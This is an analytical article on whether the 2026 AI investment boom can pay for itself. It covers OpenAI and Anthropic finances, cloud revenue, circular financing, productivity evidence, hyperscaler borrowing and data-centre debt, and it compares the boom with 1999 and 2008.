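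OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, when it lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it took in about $10 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for that quarter, calculated from profit margins published in The Wall Street Journal. The $13.5 billion operating loss reported for the same quarter in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) probably includes costs that the adjustment removes.

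Anthropic took in $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Most of this came from customers who pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third. It had run short of computing power and spent $5 billion on short-term rentals (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). It also booked a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' gifts to charity.

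| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth from the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating result, second quarter | −$10.1bn (adjusted) | +$1.0bn |
| Operating result, third quarter | −$10.9bn (adjusted) or −$13.5bn | −$0.6bn |
| Spending commitments | about $750bn through 2030 | $895bn |

Anthropic's net losses look far worse than its operating results. Its first prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and it lost another $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of the third-quarter loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the shares it may have to hand over, and it must record the increase as a loss. The same charge probably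 explains most of the earlier loss. The charge used no cash, so it is weak evidence about whether selling AI is profitable.

The spending commitments matter more. OpenAI has committed to buying $750 billion of computing, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Together, the two companies have promised to spend about $1.65 trillion, roughly 15 times their current yearly revenue. They can do so only if their revenue grows several times over or investors make up the difference. OpenAI expects to need investors for years. Its internal projections show it spending $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 through 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*.

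OpenAI's growth may also have stalled. It reports "annualized" revenue, a projection of yearly sales from current subscriptions and recent use. In October it put this at about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than earlier figures. Blake attributes the gap to the method of calculation, not lost sales. But the figure was still $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below what the company had hoped, and Landymore reports that insiders blamed a disappointing new model. At that rate, fourth-quarter revenue could still rise to about $12.5 billion, from $10 billion in the third quarter. If the rate stays flat after that, quarterly revenue will stop growing.

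The cloud companies' sales are much larger.

| Cloud business | Latest quarter in 2026 | Revenue | Growth in a year | Increase in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Third | $46.0bn | 39% | $13.0bn |
| Microsoft Azure | Third | $33.2bn | 48% | $10.8bn |
| Google Cloud | Second | $24.8bn | 82% | $11.2bn |

The Amazon figures come from *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), the Microsoft figures from *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), and the Google figures from *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud* (Moyo, 2026). Much of this revenue comes from ordinary storage and computing, so the year-over-year increase is a better guide to AI's contribution. For the three companies combined, that increase is about $35 billion a quarter, or $140 billion a year.

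Adding the $140 billion of cloud growth to the model makers' revenue would count some money twice. If a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $60 of it to Amazon for computing, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the break-even calculation depends only on the $100 the business paid. OpenAI and Anthropic's $108 billion is therefore a rough lower limit for what customers pay for AI. Adding all the cloud growth gives about $250 billion, which is probably too high. Neither figure includes what Google and Meta earn by using AI to sell more advertising.

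AI revenue would have to grow about 54% a year from the higher figure, or 89% from the lower one, to reach $1.4 trillion in four years. The three cloud businesses together grew about 50% in their latest year, but growth usually slows in businesses of this size.

### Investors' money and circular financing

In August 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that investors, rather than customers, were funding the AI boom's profits. Apollo's *In AI the 41 Percent Depends on the 59 Percent* (2026) compares the profit margins of 26 companies. For every $100 of sales, makers of chips and chip equipment earned an average profit of $41, while model makers lost $59. In most industries the company that deals with the final customer earns the higher margin, but in AI margins rise with distance from the customer. In Slok's view, the chip makers' profits depend on model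 makers continuing to raise money or increase sales.

The −59% average mostly reflects OpenAI's losses. Slok's group of model makers contains only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the average gives them equal weight. If Anthropic's margin was close to the 8% in its later filing, OpenAI's must have been about −126%. Weighting the two by revenue does not change the result much. In the third quarter, they lost a combined $11.5 billion to $14 billion on sales of $27 billion, a margin of −43% to −52%.

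The two companies' losses are too small to account for most of the chip makers' sales. At that rate, their investors cover about $50 billion a year, while the four largest spenders planned capital expenditure of more than $700 billion for 2026. Most of that money comes from the spenders' other businesses. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September. That covered about four fifths of what it spent on property and equipment. Customers are therefore paying for most of the chips, but many of them are buying groceries or advertising instead of AI. Amazon can sustain this spending longer than a company that has to find new investors every year, although its shareholders may lose patience.

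Slok's concern is greater when a supplier also invests in its customer, known as circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model maker, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers. If those computers cost $6 billion to run, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit. But that revenue is its own money coming back, and it has $6 billion less cash than before. In return it has a stake in the model maker, which is worth something only if other customers eventually pay for the models.

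This makes demand look stronger than it is. It also means that if the model maker runs out of money, the cloud company loses both a customer and an investment. Amazon has this relationship with Anthropic, and Microsoft has it with OpenAI. These investments continued to distort reported profits in the third quarter. Amazon's net income fell slightly despite its highest operating margin ever, because it had booked a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier. Microsoft's $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI turned into a small gain, which helped net income rise 32%. Excluding that change, earnings per share rose 18%, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

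Circular financing can be sound. A tractor maker that lends a farmer the price of a tractor is doing the same thing, and the loan is sound if the harvest earns enough to repay it. For a model maker, the comparable test is how much of its costs its customers already cover. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue covered about 97% of its operating expenses, while OpenAI's covered less than half. Outside customers were therefore paying for nearly all of Anthropic's current computing, even though Amazon owned part of the company. OpenAI's suppliers depend much more on its next round of fundraising.

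Oracle, one of those suppliers, signed a $300 billion computing deal with OpenAI in September 2025. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense*, reports that the technology writer Ed Zitron argues Oracle's survival depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. Zitron considers it an even greater danger that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta might stop buying chips. Those four companies spend far more each year than OpenAI does, which supports his ranking of the two risks.

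Investors have also treated the two model makers differently. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock-market listing ever, while OpenAI struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target.

### The case that the spending will pay

The best evidence that the spending is justified is how quickly customers are buying. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in one year. A company growing that fast could outgrow its commitments even if growth slowed sharply. If its revenue only doubled in each of the next two years, it would reach about $270 billion a year, nearly a fifth of the $1.4 trillion the whole industry needs.

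Anthropic's costs should also become easier to bear. Its third-quarter margin was 15%, excluding share-based pay and the charitable charge. The company says computing rented at short notice costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and it plans to replace those rentals with its own dedicated capacity as new data centres open.

AWS is also profitable after depreciation on the computers it uses. Its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, and its margin rose from about 35% to 39%. Unlike free cash flow, operating profit doesn't fall merely because Amazon is buying equipment for future customers. If AI were a waste of money, the first sign at a cloud company would probably be idle equipment and a falling margin, and AWS showed neither. However, the profits depend on how long Amazon assumes its chips will last.

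Amazon has also sold much of its capacity in advance. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that capacity was booked for 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*), and in July he called the demand for 2028 "striking" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). By October AWS had $578 billion of unfilled orders, more than twice as much as a year earlier (华尔街见闻, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up".

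Jassy expects AWS to grow by 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to pass $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion in five years would take 40% growth every year from the current annual rate of $184 billion. AWS alone would then collect most of the break-even sum, although some of its revenue would be unrelated to AI.

Asked in July whether the chip industry was due for a bust, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied "no, not for a while" (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denies the chip boom will go bust soon*). He argued that past chip booms followed temporary swings in demand, while this one comes from a permanent change in how computers work. He expects the industry to become five to ten times larger over the next decade. He also sees an advantage in the shortages of chips, land, electricity and construction workers, because they delay the point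 at which supply overtakes demand and the boom fails. This gives customers time to find profitable uses for AI.

Huang said the bubble would burst one day, but not soon. He profits from every chip sold, but his point about shortages doesn't depend on trusting him, because developers can't flood the market with computing power if they can't get electricity.

However, shortages also raise prices. A company that buys memory chips at 2026 prices may have to compete in 2028 with one that bought better chips for less. A sold-out data centre shows only that demand exceeds supply at today's prices. Some of the buyers are model makers spending investors' money, so demand could shrink if investors stopped funding them.

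Falling prices also make the spending harder to justify. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites research estimating that better methods make models three times more efficient every year. If competition forces providers to pass on all of that saving, customers must use three times as much AI each year to keep revenue level. So far, their use has grown faster than that. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, the number of tokens rose almost 17-fold in a year, and spending by the largest American companies rose almost sevenfold.

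By late autumn the case for the spending had weakened somewhat. Alphabet's third-quarter growth disappointed analysts, and OpenAI's sales levelled off. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, but the company's unfulfilled contracts stood at $677 billion at the end of September, almost the same as in June. New orders were down 12% on a year earlier, when an unusually large contract had raised the total. Microsoft's cloud sales were still accelerating, so the weak orders may mean only that customers had already ordered years ahead, though sales can't keep growing faster than orders for long.

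### Has AI raised productivity?

The break-even sum also implies roughly how much extra output the economy needs. If the United States has to produce 40% of the $1.4 trillion, in line with McKinsey's forecast of where companies will build, its share is about $570 billion a year, or 1.8% of a $31.5 trillion economy. American output would have to be 1.8% higher by 2031 than it would have been without AI, which takes about 0.35 percentage points of additional growth a year for five years. If the American share stays at the 58% that Goldman Sachs estimated for 2026, the additional growth needed rises to about half a percentage point a year.

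History suggests this is possible. American output per hour grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 but has grown only 1.6% a year since, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). A return to the old pace would add 0.7 percentage points a year, which is more than needed. Investors would still have to collect a large part of the gain.

There was little sign of such an effect by mid-2026. Carollo and colleagues, four economists at the Federal Reserve, reviewed the evidence on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity, mostly as it stood in June. They found that productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but that most of the improvement came before generative AI could have caused it. AI use was spreading fast, yet most firms used it lightly or not at all, and its effect on overall productivity so far appeared small. They still think large and lasting gains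 are likely.

Others already see the gains. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that a Stanford economist argued in February that productivity had taken off in 2025. The article also cites Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, who noted that information and communications companies had produced more with fewer workers and concluded that AI was making a large contribution. But those companies build and sell AI, so their results don't show whether hospitals, builders and shops benefit from buying it. The Federal Reserve economists' finding about timing is also a problem for this view, because AI can't explain an improvement that began before people used it.

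Both sides can appeal to the "productivity J-curve", the idea that measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J, after a new technology is adopted. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, applies this idea to AI. If a hospital has five of every hundred employees spend a year learning new software and rewriting procedures, it treats no more patients and also pays for the software, so its measured productivity falls. The new procedures are a valuable investment, but statisticians do not count them. The gains appear only later, when staff use what they have learned. The theory explains why early data may look disappointing, but a technology that never pays off would look the same at first.

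Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, found that the S&P 500 companies outside the seven technology giants were spending heavily on AI without any visible rise in their profit margins. Health-care companies' margins had halved since 2015, and consumer-staples companies' margins were stuck near 6%. This is weaker evidence against productivity gains than it seems. If every supermarket cuts its costs with AI and competition forces them all to lower prices, margins stay flat and shoppers get the benefit. But flat margins could still make it harder for AI companies to raise their prices, because customers who see no extra profit have little reason to pay more.

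*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses a very different method. It starts from the hyperscalers' spending and calculates the productivity gain that would justify it. In its model, a company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar's worth is expected to earn just enough to cover depreciation and the required return. If AI becomes more productive, each machine earns more, so the company wants proportionally more machines. Five companies' capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast at $755 billion for 2026 and estimated at $1.09 trillion for 2027. To justify that increase, the AI industry's productivity would have to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

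Because AI is a small part of the economy, that jump would add about five percentage points to total American growth by 2030. If further breakthroughs follow, the model gives as much as 58 points. The two contrast this with a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who looked at which tasks AI could do and how much it would save on each, and found a gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's measure excludes growth from adding more equipment, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

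Wachter and Wachter's five points would be more than enough for the economy to come out ahead. But the method assumes that the companies are investing sensibly, which people who fear a bubble doubt. It shows what the hyperscalers must believe about AI, or at least act as if they believe. If each is spending to beat its rivals, as Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America argued, their total spending could far exceed what any realistic gain would justify.

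In November, Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, put spending on data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year (Furman, 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). He believes AI is beginning to raise productivity slightly, but he called the signs "debatable and not large" and left them out of his calculation of how the boom had affected the economy.

That judgement fits the other evidence, but it doesn't mean that AI is failing the Journal's test. The gain the economy needs, between a third and half of a percentage point a year, is small. Productivity figures vary by more than that from one year to the next, and statisticians revise them later, so the 2026 data may not show whether the AI boom is paying for itself.

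## Who is lending the money, and on what terms?

The Journal was right that AI investment increasingly relies on borrowing. The five largest hyperscalers sold about $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, and about $229 billion between January and early October 2026. They still pay for most of their data centres out of earnings. But they have promised trillions of dollars in future payments, and smaller companies have borrowed heavily on the strength of those promises. By November 2026 lenders were charging more for data-centre debt, and much more to the weakest borrowers.

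### From cash to debt

Free cash flow is the money a company could still spend on building without borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $163 billion of it in 2024 and $128 billion in 2025, according to their annual results. The surplus disappeared in 2026, as Alphabet's and Meta's second-quarter results showed, and Amazon spent roughly $40 billion more on property and equipment in the year to September than its operations brought in.

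| Year | Free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Bonds sold by the largest hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $163bn | under $50bn |
| 2025 | $128bn | $108–121bn |
| 2026 | close to zero or negative at all three by midyear | $229bn by 8 October |

The 2024 and 2026 bond figures come from the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities, as reported in 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026). The two 2025 figures come from Bloomberg and Bank of America. 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录* (2026) cites both, along with the bank's $28 billion average for the years before.

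In 2025, the five hyperscalers sold bonds worth about a quarter of their capital expenditure, based on Epoch AI's count of that spending. For 2026, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts their bond sales at $228 billion to $296 billion, or 30% to 38% of the spending that Epoch AI projected. These percentages are only a rough guide to how much of the spending is funded by debt, because companies also sell bonds to repay old ones and often raise money well before they spend it. But they are consistent with former central banker Klaas Knot's estimate that debt funds about a third of AI investment.

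Totals that include other borrowers are much larger. Hyperscalers and data-centre developers together had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！* (2026). That increase made up about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide, and Amazon became the world's fourth-largest bond issuer.

The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The count includes bonds that companies sell privately to large institutions but not debt that they place directly with a few lenders, so the true total is higher.

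樊志菁 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, summarises the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of 13 November. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds (those rated unlikely to default) that non-financial companies sold in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Companies owed more than $1.1 trillion of public debt of this kind. Given how much they issued in 2026, more than half of it was probably less than a year old, so most of it has never been through a downturn.

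### How each kind of loan works

When Alphabet sells an ordinary corporate bond, it promises to repay investors with interest out of everything it earns. If its AI customers stop paying, advertising can still cover the interest. Alphabet's shareholders bear the loss, and bondholders lose money only if the whole company gets into trouble. *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that lenders trusted Alphabet enough in February 2026 for it to issue a 100-year bond.

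When a company leases a new data centre, the developer borrows the money to build it. Suppose Microsoft agrees to rent a data centre for 15 years before it is built. The developer shows the signed lease to lenders, who finance the construction because they trust Microsoft to pay the rent. Microsoft records no debt until it takes over the building. Until then, the lease is an off-balance-sheet commitment, a future payment the company has promised but does not include in its reported debts.

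Developers typically borrow 70% or more of a data centre's cost, according to *Concrete, Silicon, & Leverage* (Tunguz, 2026). If the tenant can't pay, the developer takes the first losses, and the lenders lose money only if the site is worth less than they lent. A tenant that can pay but has no use for the building still owes the rent, so its shareholders bear the cost.

Developers and technology companies often put a data centre into a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns the site and borrows against its rent. Its lenders can claim the building and the rent, but usually not the investors' other assets. If the tenant fails, the investors lose what they put in and the lenders bear any remaining losses. The Bank of England warns that such vehicles can obscure who carries the risk, partly because a large technology company may be an investor, a customer and a supplier in the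 same project.

Developers and vehicles also borrow through private credit. A default reduces the savings of the lending fund's investors or, if the lender is an insurer, the insurer's capital. Banks that lend to the funds could also lose money. The Federal Reserve found some strain in private credit before any large AI default. Share prices of business development companies, funds that lend to smaller firms, had fallen, and some funds were limiting withdrawals. The largest life insurers' use of borrowed money also remained near its historical high.

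Smaller cloud companies borrow against the AI chips themselves. Suppose one borrows $80 million towards $100 million of chips and repays $16 million a year. After two years it owes $48 million. If its customer then stops paying, the lender can seize the chips. The lender gets all its money back if it can sell them for $60 million, but loses $18 million if a new generation of chips has pushed the price down to $30 million.

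Chip makers often guarantee these lenders that the chips will hold a certain value, according to the Federal Reserve. In the example, the chip maker would pay the missing $18 million. This protects the lender but concentrates the risk on the chip maker, because a slump that ruins the cloud company would also reduce the chip maker's sales just as it had to pay out.

*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a guarantee of up to $105 billion that Nvidia has given for an Ohio campus built by the developer SB Energy. Nvidia pays if certain tenants become insolvent or fail to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. Lenders to the project are therefore relying largely on Nvidia's financial health.

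The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That is the most they could lose, and a forecast of their losses would be far smaller. The figure combines the big technology companies, which are among the safest borrowers in the world, with developers, private-credit funds and electricity companies. Nobody can judge the risk without knowing how much went to each.

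### Meta's Louisiana data centre

In October 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced a joint company to build Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the company and Meta owns 20%. The price covers buildings, power and cooling, while Meta supplies its own chips.

A vehicle affiliated with Blue Owl sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58% interest and mature in 2049. The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of them. Meta agreed to rent the campus for an initial four years, with options to extend.

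The short lease is a problem for the lenders. If the vehicle repaid the bonds in equal yearly payments over 20 years once the campus was open, each payment would be about $2.5 billion, of which $1.8 billion would be interest in the first year. The real schedule is different, but this one is close enough to show how the deal works. If Meta left after four years, the vehicle would still owe about $24 billion and have no tenant.

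Meta therefore also promised to cover a shortfall in the campus's value, up to a limit, if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation. If the empty campus is worth only $15 billion, the shortfall is about $9 billion, which Meta pays up to the limit. Any remaining loss falls first on Blue Owl's investors, until their stake is gone, and then on the bondholders. If Meta were bankrupt, the promise would be worth little and the bondholders would bear most of the loss.

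In practice, the bondholders were lending to Meta, but at an interest rate roughly one percentage point higher than on Meta's own long-term bonds. The extra interest on $27.3 billion is about $270 million a year. In return, Meta kept the debt out of its accounts and gained the right to leave the deal by making a payment.

### What the hidden trillions count

Estimates of the technology companies' hidden commitments range from half a trillion dollars to $4 trillion. They differ mainly in what they count.

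| Estimate | Amount | Companies | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | over $0.5tn | The biggest technology companies | Data-centre leases missing from balance sheets |
| Nikkei | $1.65tn | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Leases not yet begun, plus purchase and construction commitments |
| Federal Reserve | over $3tn | Seven companies | Over $1tn of leases not yet begun, plus over $2tn of guarantees and contracts |
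| Bank of England | just over $4tn | Hyperscalers | Contractual commitments and reported debt |

Axios reported the estimate by the rating agency Moody's. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei published its own figure in July, and MacroBusiness' *AI CDO anyone?* (2026) quotes Nikkei's finding that the commitments had grown eightfold in about four years and exceeded the companies' actual debt.

Microsoft's and Amazon's filings, as broken down by the investment adviser Real Investment Advice, show how Nikkei reached a much larger number than Moody's. Microsoft had $197 billion of leases not yet begun, $110 billion of purchase commitments and $32 billion of construction commitments, or about $339 billion in all. Amazon had $106 billion of leases and $104 billion of purchase commitments. The two companies' leases come to about $303 billion, more than half of Moody's figure for the whole group. Adding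 the purchase and construction commitments brings their total to $549 billion, and the other three companies account for the remaining $1.1 trillion of Nikkei's total.

The Federal Reserve's total is higher again because it covers two more companies, includes guarantees and came out four months later. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these commitments have also been growing faster than the companies' debt. The Bank of England's $4 trillion figure includes the debt itself. The seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count reported a little over $800 billion of debt, and subtracting that leaves about $3.2 trillion. The two central banks therefore roughly agree, although they may not have counted the same companies.

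None of these sums is a debt in the ordinary sense. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". "Nominal" means a dollar due in 2040 counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $15 billion to the total, but a company earning 6% interest could cover those payments with $9.7 billion today. "Maximum" means the total includes payments that may never fall due, such as guarantees. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the figure from seven companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4%. Most of the rest was the companies' own leases and orders.

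Adding these commitments to the hyperscalers' spending plans would also be a mistake. When Microsoft takes delivery of chips it has already ordered, the payment shows up as capital expenditure, so the total would count it twice.

The commitments still matter because they make it harder to stop spending. Microsoft can slow future chip orders, as Amy Hood pointed out in July, but it must honour the leases it has already signed, which run for many years.

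### What lenders charged

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve's staff remained more worried about share prices than about technology companies' debt. By August some bond buyers were becoming more selective. Alphabet was preparing a $25 billion sale, and four of the largest companies had already sold about $194 billion of bonds that year, according to *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026). In the second week of August investors withdrew a much larger share of their initial orders for new corporate bonds than before. Companies kept selling, and in mid-August US sales of high-grade bonds passed the previous record for the month.

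The biggest borrowers then seem to have slowed down. Their debt sales for the year rose from nearly $220 billion in mid-August to $229 billion on 8 October, or about $9 billion in seven weeks, compared with nearly $30 billion a month before that. Different sources compiled the two totals, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. It is also unclear whether lenders had become reluctant or the companies had raised what they needed.

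Interest rates rose sharply in the autumn. A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor gets by buying it at its current price, and is roughly the interest rate the borrower would have to pay on a new bond. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds rose from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% by 19 November. Bank analysts warned that such bonds would become much harder to sell as yields approached 8%.

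Those figures can't describe every highly rated bond, since Hyperion's lenders were already getting 6.58% in 2025. Longer-term bonds usually pay more. But a rise of two percentage points matters to a new project. To repay $10 billion over 20 years, a data centre's owner needs about $800 million a year at 5%, $940 million at 7% and just over $1 billion at 8%. At higher rates, the owner has to charge more rent or accept a smaller profit.

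Much of the increase had little to do with AI, because lenders were charging almost everyone more. The yield on ten-year American government bonds began the year a little above 4% and passed 5.3% in October, which would account for more than half of the two-point rise. Lenders had not lost faith in strong companies. The Federal Reserve found that the extra yield on investment-grade company bonds over government bonds had changed little since the spring and was still below its long-term median. For riskier companies it had risen slightly.

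CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has about $50 billion of debt. In October its unsecured bonds yielded 15% and the price of insuring its debt jumped, according to *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026). This insurance is called a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults.

CoreWeave's 15% was nearly ten percentage points more than the government paid. If lenders expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that gap would compensate them for about a one-in-six chance of default each year. Investors probably thought the chance was lower, because they want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for expected losses. Even so, CoreWeave could hardly afford to build much with new borrowing at that rate.

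Mike Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told employees that the company's signed orders were more than enough to support its debts. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that CoreWeave needed no rescue and that its cost of capital was falling. Bond investors disagreed with Huang, who is not a neutral judge because Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips.

Some lenders also worried about how much debt was still to come. Blakeley, linking to a Bloomberg report of 28 October, quotes a letter in which the heads of a large credit fund said the technology industry might have become "too complacent" in counting on "unlimited debt capital" for a $5.5 trillion build-out. At the end of November, the Bank of England's warning about higher refinancing costs still covered only weaker borrowers.

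### Could higher interest rates end the boom?

In October Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI is a valuable technology but that investors have overvalued, overbought, overbuilt and overborrowed. The article's Chinese translation, *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), summarises the rest of the argument.

The American government runs a deficit of more than 6% of the country's yearly output. When it spends $100 more than it collects in taxes, that $100 goes to somebody else, and much of it becomes company profit. Sharma estimates that more than half of American corporate profits depend on the deficit. The government borrows to cover the deficit, and AI companies are now trying to borrow from the same investors. With so many bonds for sale, buyers can insist on higher yields. If they do, AI companies that need new loans to keep building have to cut back,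 and share prices fall.

Sharma's Financial Times column (2026), which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic on 2 November, adds that indebted governments would struggle to rescue anyone. Sharma also points out that borrowing and investment are weak outside AI, so many of the businesses expected to buy AI are not thriving. He expects the weakest companies to suffer first and the rest to follow over months or years. In 2000, investors were still pouring money into technology funds long after the first big fall in share prices.

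There is some evidence that AI companies and governments are competing for money. In 2026, bond sales by hyperscalers and data-centre developers rose by twice as much as sales by governments. Christopher Wood of Jefferies warned of the same competition and thought AI spending was also adding to inflation in the short run, according to Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*. An August podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, also links the size of AI financing to rising government yields. But war with Iran, expensive oil and the Federal Reserve's rate increases pushed yields up too, and AI was probably not the largest cause.

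Sharma's historical argument, that every major boom of the past three centuries ended as borrowing became harder, is weaker. Even if that is right, harder borrowing need not end a boom, because rates have often risen without causing a crash. In September, *When do bond yields become too high?* (Labia, 2026) suggested that AI projects could halt if the ten-year government yield rose decisively above 5%. The yield passed that level in October, and the largest companies kept building. But projects that were already funded would have continued anyway, so the effect on new ones may not appear until 2027.

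The main reply is that the largest borrowers remain very profitable. If the interest rate on the $229 billion of bonds that the five companies had sold in 2026 were two percentage points higher, they would together pay about $4.6 billion more a year, less than 3% of the cash that Amazon's operations alone bring in. In *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI*, Preda (2026) reported that Sharma conceded in an interview with the German broadcaster DW that companies' finances were still fairly solid, and said that governments owed much of the excessive debt.

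Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, told CNBC that investors had treated one company after another as the sign of a coming crash, only for the market to reach new highs. But he expects higher interest rates to cut off the most speculative parts of the build-out first, beginning with CoreWeave.

Sharma says a few tens of billions of dollars of bad debt could bring down the whole AI industry, much as American mortgages set off the crisis of 2008. CoreWeave's debts are about that size, but its failure would do that much damage only if it scared lenders away from healthier developers too. Lenders showed little sign of such fear in November, when investment-grade companies were still borrowing on ordinary terms.

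Higher rates are therefore unlikely to bankrupt the hyperscalers, but they could still slow construction. Tunguz expects hyperscalers and data-centre operators to issue $4 trillion of debt over five years, which is more than the whole private-credit market and nearly as much as American states and cities owe. That is $800 billion a year, so lenders would have to stay close to the record pace of 2026 until 2031. If they returned to their 2025 level of lending, the hyperscalers would have to pay for far more of the plan with cash they no longer have to spare, and developers without that kind of cash would have to stop building.

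## Is the AI boom more like 1999 or 2008?

The AI boom resembles 1999 because companies are building so much based on forecasts of demand, and 2008 because it is hard to tell who would bear the losses. As of December 2026, it still lacked the two features that did the most damage in 2008: lenders who could demand their money back overnight, and banks with very little capital.

Those features can matter more than the size of the loss. The dot-com crash erased about $5 trillion of share value and led to a mild recession. U.S. subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) totaled about $1.3 trillion in 2007, and losses on part of them nearly caused the banking system to collapse.

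### John Authers' column

In a column published by Advisor Perspectives on 31 July 2026, John Authers of Bloomberg Opinion argued that AI shares were swinging so violently because investors suddenly feared they had been comparing AI with the wrong bubble.

Until then most had compared the boom to 1999, when share prices soared even though nobody quite knew how to make money from the internet. Authers found that comparison perversely reassuring, because canals, railways, cars and the internet all remade the economy even though their share bubbles burst. AI shares also looked less inflated than dot-com shares, because chip makers' profits had risen along with their share prices. Microsoft and Apple were much cheaper relative to profits than they had been in 1999.

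In 2008 the trouble came from lenders who had lent far too much against overvalued houses. Authers compares data centres to those houses. If nobody wants the data centres' services once they are built, the lenders who financed them could end up like the mortgage lenders whose borrowers couldn't pay.

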